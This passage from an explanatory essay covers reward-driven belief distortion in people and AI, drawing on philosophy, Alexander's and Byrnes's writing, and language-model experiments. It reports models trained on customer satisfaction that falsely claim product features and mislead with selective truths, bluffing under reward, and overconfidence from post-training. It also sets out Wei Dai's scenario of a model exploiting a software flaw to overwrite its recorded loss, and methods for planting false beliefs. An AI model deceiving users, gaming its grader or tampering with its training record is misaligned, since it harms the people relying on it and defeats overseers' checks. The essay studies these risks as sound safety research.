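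Dr. Transparent's $10 seems to qualify as an optimistic reason, because the visitor's belief is that she will get the $10. Alice's prize is harder to classify. The appearance of −2 on a screen is not good in itself, so the prize looks like a reward for merely having the belief. But under the rules, −2 appears only if she believes that it will, and so only if she wins. When a belief makes itself true, it is difficult to separate the benefits of holding it from the benefits of its being true.

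Cormick and Edelszten make a different objection to Peels. Before the visitor forms her belief, she knows that either answer would make itself true, so she has no better evidence for one than for the other. Just after forming it, she can notice that she has done so, which gives her good evidence that the money is coming. But at the moment when she is supposed to form it, she hasn't noticed this yet, so nothing has changed from her point of view. They ask why we should say that she believes it now if she didn't believe it before. Repeating the claim to herself wouldn't be enough. At most, she might do something that isn't yet believing, and come to believe once she saw that it had worked, which would be indirect control.

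This seems to prove less than they want. Peels says that the visitor's *evidence* doesn't change, which is compatible with a change in her outlook. If believing that she will get $10 means that the world appears to her that way, then acquiring the belief changes how the world appears to her. Insisting that this can't happen without new evidence assumes that nobody can believe at will. But their objection does expose a gap in the example, because Peels explains why the visitor could keep the belief and why she might want it, but not how she gets it. Shepherd likewise accepts that the case shows that believing at will is conceptually possible, assuming that the person is somehow psychologically capable of it.

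### How much the exceptions let through

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Peels's and Reisner's cases are plausibly further examples of evidence that permits more than one response. *Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions* argues against this, on the ground that epistemic rationality is about tracking truths that don't depend on the mind. Either way, the two kinds of case differ in how much harm a reward for believing could do. Someone who believes in Jones's guilt for a reward may be wrong, because Jones either committed the murder or didn't, but Alice can't be wrong if she chooses −2.

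If Nickel is right, evidence that leaves room for doubt is common, since people hear surprising reports all the time. But it is uncertain whether anyone with such evidence can believe something in order to get a reward. Roeber's exact balance between believing and suspending judgment must be much rarer, and the person walking towards the sign would pass through it in a few steps.

Beliefs that affect their own truth are also fairly common, but they rarely guarantee it. Antill mentions a tennis player whose confidence improves her game. Suppose she would have a 30% chance of winning if she were certain of losing and a 70% chance if she were certain of winning, with the chance rising linearly in between. Her confidence would then be accurate only at 50%. If she were certain of winning, she would play better but be overconfident by 30 percentage points, so she could win a prize for being certain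 only by holding an inaccurate belief. For more than one level of confidence to be accurate, her chance of winning would have to rise at least as fast as her confidence over some range. Outside thought experiments like Reisner's, people will seldom be in that position and know it, so people who could believe for a payoff only in such cases would almost never do so.

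## How training on reward can alter what a system believes

The arguments about believing at will concern people's control over their own beliefs. But a payoff could also produce a belief through the process that shaped the believer. Suppose that parents who overrate their children look after them better, so more of those children survive. Natural selection would then spread any gene that made parents overrate their children. Later parents would hold this belief because it had been useful to their ancestors, without having chosen it and even if they could not believe at will.

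Training affects an AI system in much the same way. The system doesn't have to know about its training score, want a better one or decide anything, so Hieronymi's argument, even if it is sound, doesn't rule out reward changing what a trained system believes. She holds that nobody can settle whether the butler is innocent by considering how useful it would be to think so. But rewarding a system for finding butlers innocent wouldn't give it anything to consider. It would change how much weight the system gave to fingerprints and alibis, until it judged that the evidence favoured the butler.

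### The lion that ruins the day

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander uses an example to show how dangerous it would be if reward shaped perception. Someone who visits Lion Country and gets mauled should become less inclined to make plans like that. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which plans gain or lose influence over later decisions depending on whether they turn out better or worse than expected. Seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so if the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes take in, learned by the same rule, each sighting would make the next one less likely. Eventually the person would stop seeing lions and would be eaten because she couldn't avoid them.

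Alexander infers that learning from reward shapes some brain regions, which he calls basically behavioural, but not others, which he calls basically epistemic because they find out how things are. The border between them is fuzzy. Someone who notices a yellowish blob in the corner of her eye has to turn her head to identify it, and that action may well bring bad news. Most people would turn, but plenty of people who suspect that they are behind on their taxes put off opening their budgeting program. Alexander speculates that the brain handles a subject as new as taxes partly with regions that learn from reward. If it used only those regions, people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done, regardless of the letters they received. If such regions did 5% of the work, people might at least learn not to check.

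In comments that Alexander collected in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* (2022), several readers objected that reward itself would teach people to see lions. Being eaten is much worse than being frightened, so a learner that maximized its total reward would accept the fright. Alexander replies with the example of a man who buys Bitcoin, checks the price every day and plans never to sell before he retires. He feels clever and rich when he sees a green arrow, and stupid and poor when he sees a red one. He never faces a more final reward or punishment, as someone who overlooks a lion would, yet he doesn't start to see red arrows as green.

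This answers the claim that the ultimate consequences keep people's eyesight accurate in every case, but it doesn't show that reward never affects the visual cortex. Alexander himself mentions the possibility that reward might shape vision only through very general features, so that a change big enough to make the arrow look green would also make the man worse at seeing everything else. Another commenter suggests that the regions directing visual attention do learn from reward, but that they are rewarded for noticing anything scary or exciting, so spotting a lion counts as a success.

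### A lion detector in numbers

A small calculation shows how such a penalty would distort a belief. Suppose that an animal often glimpses a yellowish shape in the grass, and that 20% of these shapes are lions. When it glimpses one, its detector gives a probability *p* that the shape is a lion. Training on prediction alone might use log loss, which is −ln *p* if there turns out to be a lion and −ln(1 − *p*) if there doesn't. The loss is small when the detector gave a high probability to what actually happened, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. On average it is

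L(*p*) = −0.2 ln *p* − 0.8 ln(1 − *p*).

The slope of this curve is (*p* − 0.2) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is zero only at *p* = 0.2. Training that keeps moving *p* down the curve will therefore bring it to 0.2, the true frequency of lions.

Now add a penalty for the distress of expecting a lion, equal to *c* × *p*, where *c* measures how unpleasant the expectation is. The slope of the penalty is *c*, so the total is lowest where

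*p* − 0.2 = −*c* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The right-hand side is negative, so *p* must be below 0.2. It settles at about 0.106 when *c* is 1 and about 0.034 when *c* is 5.

Whether this matters depends on what the animal does. Suppose that it loses 1 if it flees and 10 if it is caught, and that a lion always catches an animal that stays. By its own estimate, an animal that stays will lose 10 × *p* on average, so it should flee whenever *p* is above 0.1. With *c* = 1 the detector gives lions only about half the probability it should, but the animal still flees. With *c* = 5 the animal stays and loses 2 on average, when it would have lost 1 by fleeing.

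The same penalty does less practical harm when the lion is in plain view. The loss is then −ln *p* + *c* × *p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1 when *c* is 1 and at *p* = 0.2 when *c* is 5. The second detector is badly wrong about a lion standing in front of it, but 0.2 is still enough to make the animal run. Its errors do more harm when the shape is doubtful, which is similar to Alexander's account of people who lose track of their taxes but have no trouble seeing lions.

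The penalty for being caught should influence this animal, and it already does by setting the threshold at 0.1. If the penalty were 100, the threshold would fall to 0.01 and *p* should still be 0.2. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) argues that practical and moral stakes should affect what AI systems believe, and it favours having them do so through the threshold. For example, a program that diagnoses prostate cancer might need a scan and a biopsy to reach the confidence that a program diagnosing flu could reach from a list of symptoms. But the paper also suggests that a program giving therapy might owe it to a patient to believe that he can get better, even without evidence. An engineer who trained a system to believe that would be deliberately adding a term like *c* × *p*.

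### How a stop-gradient works

To find the gradient, a training program works backwards through the calculations that produced the score and finds how a small change in each of the system's numbers would have changed it. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as fixed during this backward pass. If the engineer puts one around *p* in the penalty, the program still adds *c* × *p* to the total but treats the penalty's slope as zero. The equation then goes back to *p* − 0.2 = 0, and the detector gives 0.2 however large *c* is.

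The animal's distress can still train the rest of the system. If another part chooses where to walk, the engineer can let the penalty change that part, so that the animal learns to stay out of Lion Country, and use the stop-gradient only to keep the penalty from changing the detector. Alexander thinks the brain is divided in this way, at least roughly.

But the detector learns only from what the animal sees. If distress teaches the animal to keep its eyes on open ground, where 2% of the yellowish shapes are lions, a detector trained purely on prediction will learn to estimate a 2% chance that any yellowish shape is a lion. That estimate is right for open ground but wrong for the bushes. The distress doesn't train the detector directly, but it distorts what the detector learns by changing where the animal looks. Clifford's shipowner misled himself in a similar way, by choosing what to think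 about.

Without a stop-gradient, a reward that counted the harm of being caught would push the other way, as Alexander's commenters said. For the animal with *c* = 5, the training score would then also include the actual average loss from its decision, which is 1 if it flees and 2 if it stays. Raising *p* from 0.034 to just over 0.1 makes the animal flee, which lowers the loss by 1 and adds much less than 1 in distress. Raising *p* further adds distress without lowering the loss. The total is therefore lowest when *p* is just above 0.1, and the detector still gives lions about half the probability it should.

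That is good enough as long as nothing else changes. Suppose the animal hurts its leg, so that it now loses 1.5 by fleeing. It should still flee, since it loses 2 on average by staying. But it estimates that loss at only about 1, so it stays. Training on the full consequences produced a number that led to the right decision only before the injury, whereas 0.2 would have led to the right decision both times.

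### Steven Byrnes on why people can't believe at will

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, thinks the human brain has a division of this kind. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), he describes a world-model, the part of the brain that predicts sensory input, and says it learns from its own prediction errors, while reward trains the part that makes decisions. Someone who opens her wallet and finds no money updates her world-model at once, however much she wanted to find some. If reward trained her world-model instead, she might spend the day reopening the wallet, expecting each time to find it full.

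Byrnes adds that he can't will himself to believe that socialists tend to be violent. But he could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty and avoid thinking about what he was doing, and his world-model would shift toward that belief. This is the same loophole as the animal's choice of where to look, and it is most of what philosophers mean by indirect control over belief.

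His account explains why the barrier is stronger on some subjects than on others. Most people don't fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. The consequences train them to check, so the part of the brain that learns from reward promotes accuracy. In politics, a false belief usually does the believer no harm and may please her friends.

Some evidence suggests that human beliefs are less well protected than this. *Forming beliefs*, a review of research on how people respond to good and bad news, reports that people learn from good news and bad news by different rules, which makes their beliefs about themselves too favourable. Byrnes could attribute this to attention, since people can dwell on good news and turn away from bad. But wanting something to be true may also affect the belief more directly.

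A commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes one way this could happen. In the essay's example, a man playing the computer game Civilization at ten in the evening tells himself that going to bed half an hour late won't matter. The commenter supposes that the brain plans by imagining a good outcome and working out what would have led to it. Done properly, this changes how likely the man is to take each action, but not the brain's estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each result. But if the brain loses track of which of these it controls, it can reach the good outcome more easily by lowering its estimate of the probability that staying up will make him tired. The stop-gradient in the lion detector prevents this sort of mistake.

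In the essay, Alexander argues that motivated reasoning was never useful itself but is a side effect of something that was. He suggests that an old system that seeks quick satisfaction has come to influence a newer one that plans ahead, giving it whatever excuses keep that satisfaction coming. Others think self-deception evolved because people argue more convincingly when they believe what they say. Alexander points out that this would explain why people deceive themselves but not how. He thinks it would be hard for genes to build a special mechanism for self-deception, and much easier for them to let reward learning extend a little further than it should.

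Byrnes comes closer than anyone else to comparing the human inability with the training of AI systems, although he doesn't mention the philosophers' debate. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* does, and says that doxastic involuntarism may apply less to AI than to people because an artificial agent might, for instance, be able to delete its stored memories. But that claim is about the agent's own control over its beliefs, not about training. One can infer from both sources that engineers who shield a world-model from reward are building a counterpart of the human barrier, but neither source makes this inference, and it depends a good deal on Byrnes being right about the brain. If people can't believe at will for some other reason, such as the one Hieronymi gives, then shielding a system from reward would have a similar effect but work quite differently.

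### Why predictive training changes the map

A system trained on prediction can reduce its error by changing its prediction or by changing the thing it predicts. A score that measures only the difference between the two should reward either change. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, asks why training nevertheless changes only the predictions.

His answer is that the training program calculates the gradient one question at a time, so it doesn't reinforce an answer for making a later question easier. Suppose a slightly worse answer to the first question in a series would make the second much easier, adding 0.1 to the loss on the first and taking 1 off the loss on the second. Giving the worse answer would lower the total loss by 0.9. But on the first question, the program pushes the system away from that answer because of the extra 0.1. On the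 second, it strengthens whatever produced a good answer to an easy question, but not whatever made the question easy.

Sometimes the same internal pattern might produce both answers, and then it would get the credit by luck. Demski thinks this wouldn't last, because other patterns could give the easy answer just as well without incurring the 0.1, and they would gradually displace it. The system's numbers affect the loss in two ways, through the quality of each answer and through each answer's influence on later questions, but in effect training adjusts them only for the first. This works like a stop-gradient on the second, although no engineer put one there. Training on reward, by contrast, often credits an action for what happens later, so it can teach a system to give up something now in order to change its situation.

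A commenter suggested that this followed only from the usual assumption that each example is independent of the others. Demski replied that the argument also covers methods that don't make this assumption, such as a learner that weights many hypotheses by how well each has predicted. A hypothesis that used its influence to make the world more predictable would lose accuracy by doing so, while its rivals would benefit from the added predictability without that loss.

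The question hardly arises in the first stage of training a large language model, when it learns to predict text. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes points out that somebody wrote the next word long before the system had to guess it, so no guess can affect it. The danger returns when people act on a system's predictions. He imagines investors who secretly watch a system that predicts share prices, buying whenever it predicts a rise and doing nothing when it predicts a fall. Their buying tends to make its predictions of a rise come true, while its predictions of a fall often fail, and after a while it stops predicting falls. The system learned this from prices that its own predictions had influenced, without being rewarded for moving the market. Its expectations have become self-fulfilling, like Alice's about the number on the display.

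Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested something close to Demski's claim. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But whenever it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made that higher guess. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began to guess above 0.5, which made their current prediction worse but the next round easier to predict.

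In the second test, a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the learner only on its current reward, so it should never have cooperated. Ordinary gradient learners didn't, but learners with the outer loop often did. Surprisingly, Q-learning, another common method, also led to cooperation without an outer loop. It keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. The learner mostly repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated after having cooperated, when rewards were higher anyway. Its estimates wrongly attributed those higher rewards to the current move.

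Krueger and colleagues used tiny problems and built the opportunity to cheat into them. The results support Demski about ordinary gradient descent, but they also show that the protection depends on the whole procedure that produces a system, including any later selection between systems. In a simulated news service, recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner than those without it and changed their readers' interests more. A company that trains several models and keeps the one with the best results is also running a crude outer loop, though with far fewer rounds of selection.

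The researchers also tried repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's bad guesses went to another. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests but didn't work well in the news service.

### Wei Dai's objection

In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai accepted that gradient descent doesn't teach a system to manipulate later questions. He doubted that this is enough to make it change only its map of the world, and not the world itself, because it might interfere with the grading of its current answer. Training can produce a system that itself pursues a goal, which AI safety researchers call a mesa-optimizer. Suppose its goal is a low number in the memory location where the training program records the loss. While the system is weak, it can achieve this only by answering well, so it does well in training. Once it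 understands the computer better, it might output a string that exploits a software flaw, take over the machine, and overwrite the recorded loss or the stored correct answer.

Another commenter said he would be very surprised if this happened. He expects systems to learn simple goals that are close to what they take in, much as people try to avoid pain and seldom think about spreading their DNA. He argued that a system would need an elaborate understanding of the computer before it could have a goal about a location in memory. Dai replied that if the training questions were varied enough, a system with a simpler goal would score slightly worse, so enough training should lead to the goal about memory.

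A third commenter suggested that this could happen gradually. A system might start with the goal of giving accurate answers, learn that a certain location in memory always holds the accurate answer, and gradually adopt the goal of matching what that location holds. If the people labelling the data sometimes made mistakes, the second goal would fit the training better than the first. Demski agreed, and concluded that ignoring later questions is a weaker property than changing only the map.

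Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that the program calculates the gradient from the steps the software is supposed to carry out, and tampering with memory isn't one of them. If a system happened to tamper successfully, the gradient would be no more likely to strengthen the habit than to remove it. Training by trial and error would keep the habit and improve it, because it depends only on results. Byrnes agrees, in a comment on the same essay, that a system with Dai's goal would score well if one appeared, but he thinks gradient descent is unlikely to create one.

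This makes Dai's story less likely but doesn't rule it out. His system does nothing wrong until it is already capable, and until then the gradient strengthens it for answering well. Some recent evidence suggests that models can come to be guided by how they are graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that later reward training of OpenAI's o3 line of models made their willingness to lie depend more on what they believed about the grader. But Dai's objection was about training on prediction, not on reward.

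Dai's system would not be a wishful thinker at first. It needs an accurate picture of the computer to break into it, and it changes the record because it can tell the record from the facts. But if training continued with the altered answers, the gradient would pull the system's predictions towards them, and its beliefs would come to fit the record it had forged instead of the facts.

### One score for the whole network

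Companies usually train a language model to predict text first and then train it further on reward, using judgments of its answers by people or other programs. Unless engineers prevent it, the resulting gradient can change any of the parameters the model used to predict text. Those parameters are not labeled according to whether they represent the world or shape how the model speaks.

The first stage of training, in which the system learns to predict text, gives some protection, because a system can't predict text well without learning a lot about what the text describes. David Chalmers suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the best possible prediction of the next word may require generally true beliefs about the world. He adds that training rewards truth only imperfectly. Where many people write the same falsehood, a good predictor has to predict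 it. Still, a preference for comfortable answers affects the score only if it is already in the text. This is one reason to think, as Byrnes does in *Foom & Doom 2*, that training on prediction is safer than training on reward.

Suppose the judges in the second stage like to hear that their business plans will succeed. A model may learn to please them by sounding encouraging while keeping an accurate internal estimate, say a 20% chance of success. Or the estimate itself may rise, and the model would then also use the higher figure when asked how much the owner should borrow. Gradient updates favor whatever raises reward, whether or not it is honest or accurate, so training may well do some of both.

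Other training can counteract this effect. If the model uses the same internal estimate to answer a hundred other questions, and the judges can check those answers, raising the estimate will lose more reward than it gains. Williams made a similar point about the father of the drowned son, who would have had to give up many other beliefs to hold the comforting one. Other training doesn't protect an estimate that affects only one pleasant answer, or one that the judges can't check.

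Some proposals deliberately make reward depend on a system's beliefs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers an agent that has to move diamonds to a certain place. Training part of the agent to predict its observations should make that part's internal states match where the diamonds actually are. The designer can then reward the agent when those states represent the diamonds as being in the right place, which avoids relying on a camera that the agent could block. But this works only if the reward can't change the predicting part. If the reward's gradient reaches that part, the agent can earn the same reward by coming to believe that the diamonds have moved, which will usually be easier than moving them. A stop-gradient prevents this by blocking that gradient, and Demski has proposed protecting a layer of a network in a similar way. However, a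 stop-gradient would not prevent the agent from learning to look only where diamonds usually are.

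## What experiments on language models show about beliefs and reports

A model's praise for a business plan does not show whether the model expects the plan to succeed. Researchers have mainly used three other ways to find out what a model believes.

### Measuring what a model believes

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. A researcher can ask the model whether a plan will succeed, offer "A" for yes and "B" for no, and treat the probability of "A" as the model's confidence that it will. This method is easy to use, but it measures the probability of an output, so training that makes a model say yes more often may raise the result even if nothing else has changed. Asking the model to state its confidence in words has the same drawback.

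Researchers can also ask many related questions and see whether one belief would explain all the answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, looks for beliefs that stay consistent across related questions, and finds that larger models pass its consistency checks more often. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took this idea further. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked 16 questions about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the assumption was

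log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *a* and *b* depend on the question but not on the case. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Weaker models did much worse. The probabilities that capable models stated in words also turned out to be fairly good measures of *z*.

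Consistency does not establish that a model believes what it says, because a model playing a role can also be consistent. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives the example of a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882, which denies all knowledge of DNA. The model could stay in character through any number of related questions.

The remaining method examines the model's internal activity, which consists of thousands of numbers, as it reads a statement. Researchers use statements whose truth they know to train a probe, a simple classifier that tells true statements from false ones using those numbers. They then apply it to the statements they want to investigate. But true statements also differ from false ones in other ways, such as how often people write them, and Sturgeon and colleagues grant that their probes may be detecting a difference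 of that kind. Context can also change a probe's readings. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes replaying a role-play about chakras in which the assistant ends up calling itself a god. The probe's readings hardly changed for general facts but reversed for questions about the conversation's subject. The model's beliefs about chakras may have changed, or the probe may have been detecting what the character would say.

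### Whether to call these states beliefs

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for attributing beliefs to a model. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists them as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the supposed beliefs should mostly be right, fit together, work the same way across subjects and guide what the model does. On a more permissive view, which Smolin and Wilder take from Goldstein and Lederman, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models meet this standard, at least for decisions like those in their experiments.

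Some evidence counts against attributing beliefs to trained models. *Superficial Beliefs* cites a finding that the credences models report violate basic axioms of probability. Smolin and Wilder rightly reply that people's credences do too, but this shows only that incoherence doesn't rule out belief. They also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons through a case, so some beliefs may belong to a single conversation and not to the trained model as a whole. Some critics deny that AI systems have beliefs in any meaningful sense. A model that can assert something its internal estimate doesn't support still differs from Williams's printing machine, though it may not decide to do so in the way he had in mind.

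For this question, it is enough if a model has internal states that track how things are and guide many of its outputs, whatever philosophers call them.

### Training a model to satisfy customers

The most direct test comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*. They took the title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. In their main experiment, an AI assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer can see only the prices, while the assistant also has a table of features. The researchers took the cheapest product and varied what the table said about the one feature the customer wanted: that the product had it, that it lacked it, or nothing at all. This gave 3,600 scenarios. They compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in this case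 rewarded it for satisfying the customer immediately. Another language model then sorted the assistant's claims. The figures for Llama-3-8b were:

| What the table said | Assistant claimed the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained model claimed the feature more often in every condition, so the customer could learn less from its claims. A measure of how closely the claims followed the table, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (perfect connection), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. More than 80% of the answers now earned the highest satisfaction rating.

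To find out whether the model had deceived itself as well, Liang and colleagues put separate multiple-choice questions to it and took the probability of the first word of its answer as its belief. They summarized the relation between belief and claim in a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ its average belief in those it claims are false, σ the standard deviation of its beliefs, and *q* the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation between belief and claim, *r*, is near 1 for an honest model and near −1 for a model that always asserts the opposite of what it believes. Both models have an index near 0, because their claims depend equally on their beliefs. An index near 1 means that a model's claims are nearly unrelated to its beliefs.

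Suppose a model gives five statements a probability of 0.9 and five others 0.1, and claims that only the first five are true. Then μ₁ is 0.9, μ₀ is 0.1, σ is 0.4 and *q* is 0.5, so *r* is 1 and the index is 0. Now suppose reward teaches it to claim that three of the unlikely statements are true as well. If its beliefs stay the same, μ₁ falls to 0.6 and *q* rises to 0.8, so *r* is (0.5/0.4) × 0.4 = 0.5 and the index rises to 0.5. If the model also came to give those three statements a probability of 0.9, the index would still be 0. A rising index is therefore evidence that a model's claims have changed without a matching change in its beliefs.

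In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285. The trained models claimed the feature much more often even when their measured belief in it was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training reduced the models' commitment to reporting the truth much more than it confused them about what was true. Another result fits this conclusion. After training, the model more often misled customers with true but selective statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, and each such statement did nearly twice as much harm to the customer's choice. It would be difficult for a model to do this so effectively if it had lost track of which statements were true.

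These results call for caution because the trained models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, were small when they came out in 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current systems. The experiment also measured belief through multiple-choice answers, which are themselves reports. The training rewarded chatty sales advice, so these answers may have stayed accurate only because the model wasn't trained to please anyone in that format. In two of the three conditions, wishful thinking also had little chance to affect the answers, because the model only had to read an entry in a table.

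### A probe from before the training

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, avoided relying on answers by using a probe. They gave a small model logic puzzles, each consisting of some facts, some rules and a statement, and asked whether the statement followed. Their reward paid an amount *b* for answering that it followed, even without a valid proof. It paid *r* for answering that it didn't follow, but only if the model also gave a correct list of everything that did. If the model gets this list right with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *p* × *r* on average while a bluff earns *b* for certain. To a first approximation, training should favour honesty when

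*p* × *r* / *b* > 1.

One starting model had a *p* of 0.77, so the threshold was a reward for an honest answer about 1.3 times the reward for a bluff. Most runs below the threshold ended in wholesale bluffing, and none above it did. A few runs just below it recovered because the model got better at making the lists.

In this condition, nothing depends on whether the model can tell that a statement doesn't follow. Bottman and Oblomkov took the probe they had fitted before the training and applied it unchanged to ten models that had ended up bluffing. Given one statement that followed and one that didn't, the probe still scored the one that followed higher 92 to 99% of the time. But the statements that didn't follow now scored higher than before. With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55 to 98% of them as following, which is also what the models answered.

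Bottman and Oblomkov take this to show that a bluffing model still represents the truth. The model certainly still represents the difference between true and false statements, but it is less clear whether it still believes that the false ones are false. A teacher who learns to pass everybody can still rank her students correctly, and her ranking won't reveal whether she now thinks they all deserve to pass. The probe may partly be reading the answer the model is about to give, or the model's own estimate that the false statements are true may have risen. Researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI have found that reward training can make a model's internal representations drift, so some of the movement may be unrelated to truth.

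### What later training leaves in place

Post-training is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. If it often changed what models believe, comparing models before and after it should show this. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, using models with seven or eight billion parameters. To find where a model stores a fact, they replaced parts of its internal activity on a false statement with the matching parts from a true one and noted which replacements changed its answer from "false" to "true". In the Llama models, the maps they made this way before and after post-training had a correlation of about 0.98 or higher. Activity from the original model usually still changed the answer when they inserted it into the post-trained model, but inserting post-trained activity into the original model often failed to do so.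 Post-training had therefore added new representations while keeping the old ones usable.

They also looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. A probe trained on the original model classified statements in the post-trained model about as well as a probe trained on the post-trained model, with differences of less than four percentage points. Pushing the model's activity along the original direction flipped its verdicts about as effectively as before, so the direction influences the model's answers. By contrast, the direction connected with refusing harmful requests changed a great deal.

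This is good evidence that post-training doesn't generally damage a model's knowledge. It is weaker evidence about whether payoffs can distort that knowledge, because the statements concerned things like which country a city is in, and presumably no judge had ever rewarded a model for getting those wrong.

Sturgeon and colleagues studied training that conflicts with what a model has already learned. They trained models to play historical figures, then probed them on claims the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that a luminous ether carries light. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time when a user challenged it. A more thorough method trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written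 description of the character, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. This method raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time.

The largest shift came from training on a narrow set of harmful examples, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Internally, falsehoods denying or excusing historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from false to true. The model defended false claims 56% of the time and relied on them in later reasoning 82% of the time. None of these experiments trained a model on user satisfaction, although training it to prefer some answers over others comes fairly close. The results still show that training on what a model says can change more than what it says. The measures can also give different results, since thorough character training produced slightly more stubborn defence than the harmful examples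 did, but less than half the internal shift.

### Why models become overconfident

Calibration is the one thing post-training clearly damages. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she is 70% sure of turn out to be true about 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times, grouping answers with the same meaning, and taking the share of answers in the largest group. Models trained only on prediction were very well calibrated when they answered directly. Their explanation is that a model that was 70% confident but right only 60% of the time could lower its prediction loss just by giving its top answer less probability, and this change is so easy that training will probably make it. The lion detector settled at 0.2 for the same reason.

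Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-training with reinforcement learning systematically breaks this calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and found that accuracy rose by 3.7% on average while calibration error rose by 13.1%. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) says that rewarding only correct answers is known to worsen calibration, and proposes an additional reward to repair it.

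This might look like reward making models believe things more firmly than they should. But a short calculation shows that it needn't be. Suppose that a model's internal estimate is 70% that a treaty dates from 1648 and 30% that it dates from 1649, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. If the model answers 1648 a fraction *q* of the time, it can expect to earn

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*,

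which is highest when *q* is 1. Reward therefore teaches it to answer 1648 every time. Anyone who measures its confidence by repeating the question will find that it is 100% sure, although its internal estimate may still be 70%. Training on prediction would have left *q* at 0.7. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a related point about tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, since a model facing such a test never loses by guessing.

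So we would expect worse calibration even if reward changed only reports, though it may have changed other things too. Du and colleagues checked one possible internal cause, a small group of neurons that adjust how widely a model spreads its probabilities, and found them nearly the same before and after post-training. The cause of the overconfidence is still unknown.

### Planting a false belief

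In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set out to change a model's beliefs and often succeeded. Their success is the best answer to the objection that beliefs look stable in these studies because the measures are too crude to register a change. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

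The researchers compared three methods. The first asserted the claim in the instructions that precede a conversation, using the most effective of 20 versions. The second edited the parts of the model that seemed to store the fact. For the third, synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world in which the claim was true. The researchers then trained the model to predict these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

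The researchers tested how deeply the model held the resulting beliefs in three ways. They checked whether a belief spread by giving the model tasks that depended on it indirectly. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They checked whether the belief was robust by telling the model that someone had just trained it on a falsehood, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used probes to compare the planted claims with things the model had learned normally.

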